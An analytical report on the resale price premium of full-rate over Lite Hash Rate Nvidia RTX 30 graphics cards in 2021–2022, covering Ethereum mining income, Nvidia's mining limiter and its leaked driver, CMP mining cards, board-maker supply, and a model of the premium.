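# The price gap between full-speed and Lite Hash Rate Nvidia graphics cards, 2021–2022

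## Ethereum mining and the graphics card shortage of 2020–2021

In 2021 Nvidia, the American maker of graphics chips, began selling GeForce RTX 30 cards that ran games at full speed but mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at roughly half speed. Nvidia called them Lite Hash Rate (LHR) cards. Full-rate cards, which lacked the limiter, stayed in circulation, and buyers could get either version of several models. The price difference between the two versions, called the premium here, is a rare market measurement of what buyers pay to avoid a restriction built into hardware. This report covers how large the premium was and how long it lasted.

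The evidence is patchy because few people recorded the prices of a card's full-speed and Lite Hash Rate versions on the same day. Where both prices exist, they allow a direct comparison. A price gap between two different models, one with a limited hash rate and one without, is only an indirect comparison because the models also differ in other ways. A single buyer's or seller's report is anecdotal evidence.

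### How a graphics card earned money

Ethereum is a public ledger of transactions. Computers around the world add entries to it in batches called blocks. Until September 2022, it used a system called proof of work, in which miners competed to add each block by repeatedly running data through a mathematical function until one of them found an output below a set target. According to *Proof-of-work (PoW)*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, the winner of each block received two new ether (the network's coin) and part of the transaction fees.

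Each guess is a hash, and a machine's guessing speed is its hash rate. The usual unit is millions of hashes per second (MH/s) for one graphics card and trillions (TH/s) for the whole network. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, explains that nobody could measure the network's hash rate directly. Analysts inferred it from the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block. The software raised the difficulty when blocks came too quickly and lowered it when they came too slowly, which kept the pace at about one block every 13 seconds. Adding more cards therefore split roughly the same daily amount of ether into smaller shares.

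A card's daily income follows directly:

income = (card's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × (the day's block rewards + fees) × price of ether − electricity

*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) measures mining profitability by dividing an hour's rewards and fees, in dollars, by the number of hashes the network performed in that hour. By this measure, a card running at half speed earns half as much before electricity costs.

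In mid-April 2021 the mining difficulty was 6,847 trillion, according to *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), an archive of resale prices from the technology site Tom's Hardware. At that difficulty, a card making 60 million guesses a second would have needed about 1,320 days, or 3.6 years, to find one block on average, earning 0.0015 ether a day plus fees. At 13 seconds a block, the same difficulty implies a network of about 527 TH/s. By 20 May the network had reached 643 TH/s, according to an estimate McDonald quotes, which reduced the same card's share by 18%.

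Few owners of a single card would wait 3.6 years for a reward that might come late or never. Most miners therefore joined pools, which combine many machines and divide the rewards according to the work each one does, giving members a fairly steady income.

### The cards

Ethereum's guessing function uses memory heavily, so a card's mining speed depends more on its memory than on its graphics processor. Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021) lists speeds for five of the seven models in the table, measured with adjusted clock speeds and power limits. The RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3070 have the same memory and mine at nearly the same speed, although the 3070 is faster in theory and its list price (the retail price Nvidia suggested at launch) was $100 higher.

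| Model | Launch | List price | Unrestricted hash rate (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | $329 | 48.6 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 2 December 2020 | $399 | 60.6 |
| RTX 3070 | 29 October 2020 | $499 | 61.3 |
| RTX 3070 Ti | 10 June 2021 | $599 | about 80 |
| RTX 3080 | 17 September 2020 | $699 | 93.9 |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 3 June 2021 | $1,199 | at most about 120–130 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 September 2020 | $1,499 | 106.5 |

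The 3090 figure is on the low side. Tom's Hardware tested Nvidia's own version, whose memory overheats, while the mining service NiceHash listed 120 MH/s. The 3070 Ti figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3070 Ti Crypto Mining*. For the 3080 Ti, Peddie says only that it falls within or below the 3090's range of 120 to 130 MH/s, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. Nvidia sold the 3060, 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti with the limiter from the start, so their entries give the speeds the hardware could reach without it.

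### The shortage

The RTX 30 series arrived in autumn 2020, when people working and studying at home during the pandemic were buying computers and chip factories could not keep up. In *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market*, Dow reports figures from Jon Peddie Research, which has tracked graphics cards ("add-in boards", or AIBs) since the 1980s. Manufacturers shipped 11.0 million cards in the last quarter of 2020, 6.5% fewer than a year earlier, while shipments of desktop processors rose 5.2%. Nvidia and AMD were short of parts, and resellers used bots to buy cards as soon as shops listed them.

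Costs also rose. Peddie writes that some components other than the graphics chip had gone up by as much as 70% since the start of 2021. Driscoll (2021), who collected sales records from eBay and the resale site StockX, reports that new American tariffs raised resale prices by 6 to 25% for every RTX 30 model then on sale except the 3090. Driscoll counted 49,580 cards sold on the two sites by early 2021 for $61.5 million, of which resellers kept about $15.2 million as profit. Many of the sellers were amateurs, and 22% had sold exactly one card.

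The number of cards that went to miners is less certain. Technology sites repeated Peddie's estimate that about 700,000 cards, worth about $500 million, went to miners and speculators in the first quarter of 2021, or 25% of those shipped. The estimate rests on the "attach rate", the ratio of graphics cards shipped to PCs shipped, which had recently jumped from 25% to 50%. Dedicated miners buy cards without buying PCs, so Peddie attributes any excess over the ratio's normal trend to them.

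This number is uncertain for several reasons. The calculation counts gamers who put a new card into an old PC during lockdown as miners, and it misses gamers who mined overnight. Peddie concedes the second problem and also that the shortage had made the model less precise than in 2017. The dollar figure is even more questionable, because the same article calls prices too volatile to put a market value on the miners' impact.

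The 25% figure makes sense only as a share of high-end and midrange cards, which are the ones Peddie's model covers. If 700,000 cards were 25% of all cards shipped, the total would be 2.8 million, but Dow counts 11.0 million in the previous quarter. If total shipments stayed about level, the share of all cards would be closer to 6%.

It is uncertain how many graphics cards miners bought. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all graphics processors produced between October 2020 and March 2022. Tom's Hardware suggested that miners bought at least half of the cards sold in early 2021, but called this a guess. Nvidia estimated its sales to miners at $100 million to $300 million for the last quarter of 2020.

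### Resale prices in early 2021

Prices are better evidence of miners' activity than shipment counts are. The January and February averages below come from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Pricing for All GPUs Continues to Rise Due to Mining (Updated)* (2021), and the later ones come from the site's price archive. The numbers in brackets are multiples of list price.

| Model | First week of January | Mid-February | 20–30 March | 31 March–13 April |
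|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | not yet on sale | not yet on sale | $931 (2.8) | $922 (2.8) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $690 (1.7) | $920 (2.3) | $1,298 (3.3) | $1,320 (3.3) |
| RTX 3070 | $804 (1.6) | $940 (1.9) | $1,357 (2.7) | $1,381 (2.8) |
| RTX 3080 | $1,290 (1.8) | $1,593 (2.3) | $2,177 (3.1) | $2,246 (3.2) |
| RTX 3090 | $2,087 (1.4) | $2,379 (1.6) | $3,016 (2.0) | $3,063 (2.0) |

The 3060 Ti nearly doubled in price in under three months. In January it sold for $114 less than the 3070, close to the difference between their list prices. By mid-February the gap had shrunk to $20, and in the week of 18 to 24 February the 3060 Ti cost more than the 3070. Gamers had no reason to pay more for the slower card, but the two cards were nearly equivalent for mining.

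Late-March eBay prices, divided by hash rate, also suggest that buyers were largely paying for hash rate. The 3060 Ti cost about $21 per MH/s, the 3070 $22, the 3080 $23 and the 3090 $28 (or $25 using NiceHash's speed for it). At list price, the 3090 cost more than twice as much per MH/s as the 3060 Ti, but on eBay it cost only about a third more.

In late February 2021, Tom's Hardware estimated that a 3060 Ti earned $5.67 a day after electricity costs and a 3080 earned $8.84. At that week's median eBay prices, a buyer who mined around the clock would have recovered the purchase price in 213 and 232 days respectively, if that income had held steady. But daily income was not stable. In that week alone, mining difficulty had risen 5% and the price of ether had fallen 14.4%.

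Graphics cards would probably have sold well above list price in early 2021 even without mining. The GTX 1650, an older budget card of little use to miners, was selling at about twice its launch price. The 3060 sold for 2.8 times list price despite its limiter, although a driver that Nvidia released by mistake soon after the launch had disabled the restriction. Some of the demand for cards like the 1650 probably came from gamers whom miners had priced out of better ones, however.

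### eBay and StockX as sources of prices

On eBay, anyone can sell a card in any condition, by auction or at a fixed price, under any title. An "eBay price" is therefore an average compiled from thousands of inconsistent listings. Some sellers offered only a photograph of a card or its empty box. Driscoll searched for words such as "picture" and "box only", checked sellers with little feedback by hand, and excluded every sale below list price. Excluding those sales was harmless while cards sold at double their list price, but it would have distorted the average once prices fell.

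Filtering cannot fix other problems with the data. Tom's Hardware warned that many listings in the sold data were marked "auction ended by seller", which does not necessarily mean that the card sold. The site also wondered how many cards had been bought on eBay and resold there at a higher price. eBay was also a small part of the market. Tom's Hardware thought that shops such as Amazon and Newegg probably sold at least ten times as much.

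StockX works more like a stock exchange. Buyers bid for a specific product, sellers post asking prices, and a sale goes through automatically when the two meet, according to Fortune (2019). The seller then sends the item to a StockX centre for checking before it goes to the buyer, according to *StockX*, from Harvard's D3 Institute. A StockX price therefore refers to one exact product, which makes it suitable for comparing two nearly identical cards. The drawback is lower volume, as Driscoll counted 10,616 RTX 30 cards on StockX and 39,064 on eBay.

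Prices also differed between the two sites. In the last week of Driscoll's data, the four models sold for 7 to 10% more on eBay than on StockX, though this compares eBay medians with StockX averages. For a 3080, the difference was $131. Prices varied even more by manufacturer. On eBay, a 3080 from Zotac averaged $1,200, while Nvidia's own version averaged $1,442. Comparing a full-rate price from one site with an LHR price from the other, or comparing cards from different manufacturers, can therefore show a gap of $100 or more that the limiter did not cause.

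### The promised end of mining

People in this market knew that Ethereum mining was supposed to end, because Ethereum's developers planned to replace proof of work with proof of stake. Under proof of stake, people deposit ether as a guarantee of good conduct, and software picks at random which of them adds the next block. Computing power brings no advantage, so miners would no longer be able to earn ether with graphics cards.

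The date of Ethereum's switch away from mining was uncertain. In 2015 the developers had introduced a "difficulty bomb", code that would eventually make mining so slow that the network would have to switch, but they kept postponing it. Hashrate Index's *Ethereum Developers Delay Difficulty Bomb Until June 2022* describes one postponement, proposed in late 2021. In 2022 Bloomberg's *Ethereum's 'Difficulty Bomb' Delay Is Bad News for Revamp* reported that another might delay the switch, which the developers had been promising for years. Yet in mid-2021 Raevenlord's *Secondary Market GPU Pricing in Downtrend* had described the switch as imminent and given it as one reason miners were selling their cards.

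Ethereum's switch away from mining, known as the Merge, came on 15 September 2022. Someone who bought a 3060 Ti in late February 2021 and needed seven months of mining to recover the price had almost nineteen months to do it, though nobody could have counted on that at the time.

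## February to May 2021: Nvidia introduces the mining limiter

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia's stated aim in the announcement, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), was to get GeForce cards to gamers. Nvidia also introduced Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), a separate line of cards for miners that had no display outputs.

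Nvidia did not limit the RTX 30 cards it had already launched, and probably could not have. It had already published drivers (the software a computer uses to control a graphics card) that let the 3060 Ti, 3070, 3080 and 3090 mine at full speed. Miners could keep using those drivers instead of later ones, as Smith and Cutress point out in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021). The desktop 3060 was new, so Nvidia could build the limiter into its drivers from the start.

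### How the limiter worked

Ethereum mining is easy to tell apart from other work because the card spends nearly all of its time fetching data from scattered places in memory. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes the steps. The miner first loads a dataset of about 4 GB into the card's memory. For each guess, the card computes a starting value, reads the data at a position that depends on that value, and mixes the two. The result determines where the card reads next, and the card repeats this 64 times before checking the final number against the target.

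Nvidia's driver checked for signs of Ethereum mining and slowed the card when it found them. Nvidia published few details, and Smith and Cutress could not tell whether the driver lowered the chip's clock speed or shut off part of the chip. Games were unaffected, and so were some other kinds of mining. Mott notes in *Nvidia Is Halving the Ethereum Hash Rate of New RTX 3080, 3070* that a 3060 could still mine other cryptocurrencies at a profit.

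The limiter's weak point was that anyone can replace a driver. Before the launch, PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported Nvidia's answer, a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the firmware stored on the card). It used digital signatures, so a card would reject an altered driver. Smith and Cutress were sceptical because miners needed to defeat only one driver and could then use it on every 3060.

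### The accidental driver

In the second week of March 2021, Nvidia itself gave developers and Windows testers a preliminary driver, 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter, so miners did not have to break it themselves. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the 3060 mined at full speed with this driver. Notebookcheck reported an increase from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s.

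Nvidia said that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains why the withdrawal came too late. The driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature, so cards accepted it. It had no expiry date, and many people already had copies they could share.

The driver mainly benefited people with one or two cards in an ordinary PC. It ran on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux. It also still checked the width of the card's connection to the motherboard, and mining rigs typically attach many cards through narrow connections. Smith estimated that an unrestricted 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit. A buyer who paid the late-March eBay average of $931 would have recovered that amount in about six months if that profit had lasted.

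Some people suspected that the leak was deliberate. *Nvidia's RTX 3060 Flood in August* (Tom and KarbinCry, 2021) quotes an anonymous source who said that Nvidia wanted to raise demand for the 3060 among miners. The article offers no document to support the claim, and its site, Moore's Law Is Dead, mostly publishes industry rumours. Nvidia also made some effort to close the loophole, which fits an accident better but does not rule out a deliberate leak.

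Nvidia repaired the limiter in mid-May with a revised 3060. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* quotes Nvidia's note that cards shipped from then on required a driver with an updated limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* makes an educated guess that Nvidia blew tiny fuses in the new chips to block the old BIOS. The new BIOS would then reject old drivers, including 470.05, and the new drivers would enforce the limit. Cards already sold could still use the leaked driver.

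### The announcement of 18 May

On 18 May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which would start shipping later that month. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that manufacturers would put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box and in shop listings. TechPowerUp reported that the cards themselves would also have a sticker.

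The new cards had slightly different chip numbers. The full-rate 3070 used the GA104-300, for example, and the LHR version used the GA104-302, according to *NVIDIA RTX 30 Lite Hash Rate series*. Their new BIOS required driver 466.71 or later, as Smith reports in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021). This prevented owners from going back to the full-speed drivers Nvidia had published for the original cards.

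Nvidia stated that the limit did not apply to cards people had already bought. Mott thought this was probably to avoid class-action lawsuits. Smith suspected that the labels also had a legal purpose, since Nvidia was adding a restriction that the original cards did not have. The labels gave buyers a simple way to tell the two versions apart.

Nvidia eventually used three versions of the limiter. The table combines the few available measurements of limited cards with unrestricted speeds from Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The unrestricted speeds are rounded figures for tuned cards. Speeds in brackets are estimated as half the unrestricted speed.

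| Limiter | Card | Sold with it from | Limited speed (MH/s) | Unrestricted speed (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | RTX 3060 | February 2021 | 25 | 50 |
| Version 2 | RTX 3060, revised | mid-May 2021 | 20–22 | 50 |
| Version 2 | RTX 3060 Ti | late May 2021 | (30) | 60 |
| Version 2 | RTX 3070 | late May 2021 | (30) | 60 |
| Version 2 | RTX 3080 10 GB | late May 2021 | (49) | 98 |
| Version 2 | RTX 3080 Ti | June 2021 | 58 | 120 |
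| Version 2 | RTX 3070 Ti | June 2021 | (40) | 81 |
| Version 3 | RTX 3080 12 GB | 2022 | (58) | about 116 |
| Version 3 | RTX 3050 | 2022 | (17) | about 33 |

The figures for the revised 3060 and the 3080 Ti come from Shilov's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*. The Chinese site Expreview tested the 3060 and found that the new limiter started immediately, whereas the old one took some time to react. The 3080 Ti figure is weaker evidence because it comes from a post on the Chinese social network Weibo before the card launched. Tom's Hardware lists 104 and 30 MH/s for the two version 3 cards and states that these are 90% of the full rate, which would put their unrestricted speeds at about 116 and 33 MH/s.

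A limited card also used a lot of electricity for its speed. The 3080 Ti in the Weibo post drew 299 watts at 58 MH/s, while Smith and Cutress list 290 watts for a 3090 at 121 MH/s. The 3090 figure probably reflects careful tuning, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But if power use falls by less than half when speed halves, the limiter cuts a miner's profit by more than half.

### Which cards allow a clean comparison

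Buyers of the 3060 Ti, 3070 or 3080 could now choose between two versions that differed in little except mining speed. Nvidia said that the new cards matched the old ones in games and other computing. Smith had not seen the limiter interfere with anything but mining on the 3060, and he expected the same of the faster models. Nvidia announced no separate list price for the LHR versions. If a full-rate 3070 sold for more than an LHR 3070 from the same manufacturer on the same day, mining was the obvious reason.

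This price gap is easier to interpret than most price differences between restricted and unrestricted products. Nvidia removed one feature, which most gamers did not use, and resale prices were free to move. A manufacturer that sells a cheaper version of a product normally removes several features at once and sets both prices itself.

The premium on used full-rate cards may still understate what full mining speed was worth. These cards were usually older than LHR cards, and miners might have run them day and night for months. Buyers who worried about wear or a shorter remaining warranty would have paid less for them.

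The other models are less useful:

- **RTX 3090:** Nvidia never limited it. Smith's explanation is that a $1,499 card earned a poorer return than a 3080 or 3060 Ti, so fewer miners wanted it.
- **RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti:** These had no full-rate version, and neither did the 3050 or the 12 GB version of the 3080, so their prices allow only indirect comparisons.
- **RTX 3060:** Every card had a limiter, but owners of the first version could get around it with the leaked driver. Few boxes mentioned a limit at all, although Gigabyte listed its revised cards as "Revision 2.0".

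Prices from 2022 can also be misleading because a seller who wrote "3080 LHR" could have meant either the limited 10 GB card or the faster 12 GB version. Both cards' boxes carried only the label "LHR".

### Nvidia's cards for miners

Nvidia had already tried to separate miners from gamers during the mining boom of 2017–18, when it also launched mining processors. According to an order by the SEC, the American financial markets regulator, senior managers wanted to capture miners' demand while protecting the gaming business and its supply of chips. When that boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones. Miners could not resell cards without display outputs to gamers. Smith and Cutress add that separate mining cards let Nvidia charge miners whatever they would pay without raising prices for gamers.

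The CMP cards compared poorly with full-rate GeForce cards. The 90HX mined at 86 MH/s and drew 320 watts, while a tuned 3080 reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts. The 40HX managed 36 MH/s on 185 watts, against 60 MH/s on 120 watts for a 3060 Ti. Smith and Cutress thought the 90HX would make financial sense only at around $600.

Nvidia's CMP mining cards looked much better when compared with limited cards. At half speed, a 3080 would mine at about 49 MH/s and a 3060 Ti at about 30 MH/s, slower than the 90HX and the 40HX respectively. The limiter therefore gave miners who could not find full-rate cards a reason to buy CMPs.

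Nvidia published no list prices for CMPs. Xing gives approximate 2021 market prices of $1,400 to $1,700 for the 90HX and $600 to $700 for the 40HX. At the midpoints of those ranges, both cost about $18 per MH/s, compared with $21 to $23 for the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 on eBay in late March. The comparison is indirect and very rough, because Xing's prices are averages for the year and the eBay prices date from near the peak. Still, a discount would make sense, because the CMPs used more electricity and their owners could not sell them to gamers afterwards.

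Sales rose for two quarters and then collapsed. The table shows CMP revenue next to Nvidia's gaming revenue, which includes GeForce cards.

| Quarter ending | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue | CMP as a share of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | $155 million | $2,760 million | 5.6% |
| 1 August 2021 | $266 million | $3,061 million | 8.7% |
| 31 October 2021 | $105 million | $3,221 million | 3.3% |
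| 30 January 2022 | $24 million | $3,420 million | 0.7% |

In Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021), held on 26 May, the company forecast $400 million of CMP sales for the second quarter of fiscal 2022 and said the cards had helped its profit margin. Sales fell a third short of the forecast. Nvidia's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript of the August call, attributes the shortfall to lower mining profits. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* reports that Nvidia then expected only a "minimal contribution" from CMPs. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* puts CMP sales for the fiscal year at $550 million.

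Nvidia had a commercial interest in the limiter beyond pleasing gamers, but direct income from CMPs was a small part of it. Avoiding another flood of used cards was probably worth more. The share of gaming revenue that came from miners is unknown, and Nvidia said it could not easily tell.

### Board makers and the supply of full-rate cards

Nvidia makes the chips, but companies such as Gigabyte, Zotac and MSI build and sell most of the cards. Their incentives differed from Nvidia's because they could earn more by continuing to make full-rate cards if miners would pay extra for them.

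In May 2021, Smith expected the remaining full-rate cards to sell out quickly. TechPowerUp predicted two second-hand markets, including one where miners would pay inflated prices for full-rate cards. In June, a poster in a forum thread on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3070 Ti Review* reported that an Nvidia representative had confirmed full-rate 3070s and 3080s were being phased out. These accounts suggested that the stock of full-rate cards could only shrink as cards wore out.

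By late July, however, Tom and KarbinCry were reporting that most of the cards reaching the shops they had contacted were full-rate, and that the same would be true of August deliveries. TweakTown's *NVIDIA isn't clear with AIBs on making GPUs gimped for crypto mining* quotes two of their anonymous sources. A retailer had assumed that the full-rate 3070s arriving in mid-July were the last of the old stock, but they kept coming. A source at a board maker said that Nvidia was still supplying the older chips and was letting some companies switch more slowly than others. According to this source, board makers intended to "drag this process out" because they expected full-rate 3070s to sell for more, and to keep doing so for longer.

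This evidence of a premium is anecdotal and includes no figure. TweakTown's article repeats the same sources, so it adds no independent support. The account is plausible because the board maker's source admitted to a motive that reflected badly on the industry, but a handful of contacts is too few to show how common the practice was.

Nvidia's figures seem to contradict this account. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2021) states that LHR products made up over 80% of this generation's GeForce chips shipped between early May and 1 August. Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia counted chips, which reach shops as finished cards only weeks later. Its figure also covered all models, including the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti, which had no full-rate version. The remaining chips, less than a fifth of the total, could have included a large share of that summer's 3070s.

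By the quarter that ended in January 2022, nearly all of Nvidia's desktop shipments were LHR, so the supply of full-rate 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards probably kept growing for some months after the May announcement and had nearly stopped growing by the end of the year. The extra cards would have held the premium down in summer 2021, when the first LHR versions reached buyers. The premium should have risen later as fewer new full-rate cards arrived, but by then miners had begun to recover the lost speed with software. *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reports that by May 2022 they had partly or fully defeated all three versions of the limiter.

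## What a full-rate card was worth to a miner in summer 2021

The limiter halved a card's Ethereum income, but an LHR card should probably have sold for more than half the price of a full-rate one, because gamers wanted LHR cards too and lost nothing to the limiter. An estimate of its price has to include what both miners and gamers would pay.

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, supplies most of the model. It depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would walk away if the price rose slightly. When that buyer is a miner, competition among miners should push the price of a card up until it equals the income they expect from it:

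C = a × H × E × T

- C is the price of the card in dollars.
- a is the amount of ether that 1 MH/s earns in a day.
- H is the card's hash rate in MH/s.
- E is the price of ether in dollars. Wilson assumes that miners treat today's price as the best forecast of later ones.
- T is the number of days of income that the miner counts on.

If nothing else in the equation changes, a 1% rise in ether raises the card's price by 1%.

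When the marginal buyer is a gamer, the card's price equals what gaming on it is worth to that buyer, and the price of ether has no effect on it. Such a card also costs more per MH/s, since the gamer has outbid miners for it. Wilson therefore predicted that only the cards with the lowest price per MH/s would have prices that followed the price of ether.

### Wilson's test on StockX prices

Wilson collected daily StockX prices from 3 June to 1 September 2021 for four Founders Edition cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name. He preferred StockX to eBay partly because StockX sells only unused cards. He left out other manufacturers' cards because they often went a day or more without a sale. He then compared each card's daily price changes with ether's. The hash rates and daily incomes come from the mining site Minerstat on 2 September.

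| Model | Hash rate (MH/s) | Average price | Price per MH/s | Daily income | Change in card price with a 1% rise in ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 121.2 | $2,308 | $19.05 | $14.55 | 0.08% (not significant) |
| RTX 3080 | 97.9 | $1,661 | $16.97 | $11.75 | 0.22% |
| RTX 3070 | 61.8 | $1,103 | $17.85 | $7.42 | 0.05% (not significant) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60.2 | $1,027 | $17.05 | $5.55 | 0.19% |

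The results fit the prediction, because the 3080 and 3060 Ti were the cheapest per MH/s and only their prices had a statistically significant link with ether. The 3060 Ti's income figure looks like an error, because at the other three cards' rate of 12 cents per MH/s, it would have earned $7.23.

Wilson's prices are probably all for full-rate cards, although he never mentions the limiter and does not explain why the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti had much lower hash rates than the 3070 and 3080. James reports in *There will be no anti-mining LHR versions of existing Nvidia Founders Edition* that Nvidia said in May 2021 it had no plans for LHR Founders Editions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 or 3080. Wilson's $1,661 average for a 3080 is therefore usable as a full-rate price, but his study has no LHR price to compare it with.

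The differences between the four cards are less certain than they appear in the table. The margin of error for the 3070 runs from about −0.15% to 0.26%, which includes the 3080's result, so the 3070 may have followed ether just as closely without the test detecting it. Ether also explained less than 8% of the daily variation in the 3080's price and about 3% in the 3060 Ti's.

When Wilson extended the data to 4 December, the 3080's response fell to 0.15% and the 3060 Ti's to 0.03%, which was no longer significant. He suggests that the approaching end of Ethereum mining had weakened the link. The 3060 Ti's original result was only just significant, so chance could also explain the change.

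### Why card prices moved less than ether

Even the 3080's response was far below the 1% the equation predicts. One likely reason is that card prices took longer than a day to adjust. Bloomberg News' *You can already see Ethereum-mining chips starting to get cheaper* (2021) reported on 21 May that ether had fallen about 42% from its peak on 12 May, while the 3080's StockX price had only started to slip.

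Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, found the same delay in a year of Amazon prices for the RX 6700 XT, an AMD card with no limiter. A change in ether's price had no significant effect on the card's price that day, but over the long run a 1% rise in ether was associated with a rise in the card's price of 0.31% in the United States, 0.33% in Germany and 0.60% in Japan. In the United States, about 8% of any gap between the card's price and its long-run level closed each day. The US result is the least secure of the three because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for this kind of statistical test.

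Monthly eBay averages are less consistent. TechSpot (2021) found that ether fell 22% between its June and July surveys while the 3080 fell 17%, from $1,948 to $1,623. Better supply probably lowered all prices, since the GTX 1650, which was of little use to miners, also fell 16%. By late August ether had risen about 60%, but the 3080's average had risen only 1% (TechSpot, 2021). Mining income had grown by 20 to 30%, because more machines were competing for the rewards and a change to Ethereum's rules had cut miners' fees. The August average also included more LHR cards, which sold for less.

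Price levels are better evidence that miners were setting the prices of full-rate cards. As on eBay in March, the cards cost similar amounts per MH/s despite very different list prices. In Wilson's data, the 3090 cost only 12% more per MH/s than the 3060 Ti.

### The premium the limiter should have produced

Wilson's model can be extended to two versions of the same card. Suppose that M is what a miner would pay for the full-rate version, G is the gamer price, and s is the share of full mining speed that the LHR version keeps. Each version goes to whichever group offers more, so:

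premium = max(M, G) − max(s × M, G)

Here "max" means the larger of the two values in brackets. If gamers would pay less than the LHR card's mining value, miners set both prices and the premium equals the full value of the lost mining speed. If gamers would pay an amount between the two cards' mining values, miners set the full-rate price and gamers set the LHR price. If gamers would outbid miners even for the full-rate card, there is no premium.

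Wilson's average 3080 price of $1,661 equals about 141 days of income at his figure of $11.75 a day. A card running at half speed would earn $831 in that time, so if only miners were buying, the premium for a full-speed card would also be $831. But if gamers would pay $1,200, an illustrative figure, an LHR card would sell for that much and the premium would be $461.

Miners almost certainly expected to wait longer than 141 days to earn back the price of a 3080. That figure divides the card's average price for the whole summer by income from a single day, when ether was worth about $3,800. Tom's Hardware recorded ether jumping from about $3,100 to over $3,900 in early September, then dropping back to about $3,450.

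Other figures imply a longer payback time. Ethereum miners took in $1.03 billion in July, according to The Block's *Ethereum miner revenue higher than Bitcoin's for third month running* (2021). The Cryptonomist, a cryptocurrency news site, puts the network's lowest hash rate that summer at 480 TH/s. These figures imply that miners earned at most 7 cents per MH/s a day, or $6.80 for a 3080. At that rate, the card would have taken at least 245 days to earn back $1,661. TechSpot's July estimate was 355 days on average across cards. In mid-September, Tom's Hardware put a 3080's income after electricity at just over $5 a day and its payback time at nearly a year.

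None of this changes the premium in the simple model, because a half-speed card earns half as much as a full-speed card whether the period is 141 days or 355. The premium depends instead on the price miners paid for the full-rate card, which Wilson observed directly.

The gamer price is harder to estimate. At Christmas 2020, when mining paid much less than it did the following summer, the 3080 was selling for about 170% of list price, or $1,190, according to Driscoll. Game consoles provide a second estimate, because they were also scarce but did not attract miners. In September 2021, the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X were selling on eBay for about 60% above list price, according to Tom's Hardware. The same markup would put a 3080 at about $1,120. Both estimates are indirect, but they make $1,200 a reasonable starting point.

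The table shows how the 3080's premium changes with the gamer price, at half speed and with speed restored to 70%.

| Gamer price | Premium at 50% speed | Premium at 70% speed |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | $831 | $498 |
| $1,000 | $661 | $498 |
| $1,200 | $461 | $461 |
| $1,400 | $261 | $261 |
| $1,700 | $0 | $0 |

At 70% of full speed, the LHR card is worth $1,163 to a miner. That is less than the $1,200 gamers would pay, so gamers would still set its price and the premium for a full-rate card would not change. Software would have to raise the card above 72% of full speed before miners outbid gamers.

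The price gamers pay also depends on supply, because some will pay more than others. As more LHR cards reach the market, sellers have to accept lower bids, so the premium for full-rate cards can widen even if mining income doesn't change.

TechSpot's August survey allows a rough check. On eBay, LHR 3080s were selling for $1,400 to $1,500 and full-rate ones for $1,800 or more. The survey compares the two types directly, but its price ranges cover many manufacturers' cards rather than matched pairs. By then, mining software could run LHR cards at about 70% of full speed, which would have made an LHR 3080 worth about $1,260 to a miner. LHR 3080s sold for more than that, so gamers were probably setting the price, and $1,200 was too low an estimate of what they would pay.

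The LHR version of the 3060 Ti, by contrast, sold for close to what miners should have been willing to pay. It cost around $850, while full-rate cards cost at least $1,250, and 70% of $1,250 is $875. If the match was more than a coincidence, miners were setting the price of both versions.

### Electricity, resale value and other coins

Because miners also pay for electricity, the limiter cuts their profit by a larger percentage than it cuts their speed. WhatToMine's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 LHR* lists a 3080 as drawing 260 watts at 98 MH/s, which would cost 62 cents a day at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Judging by the leaked test of the 3080 Ti, the limiter may not lower that cost much.

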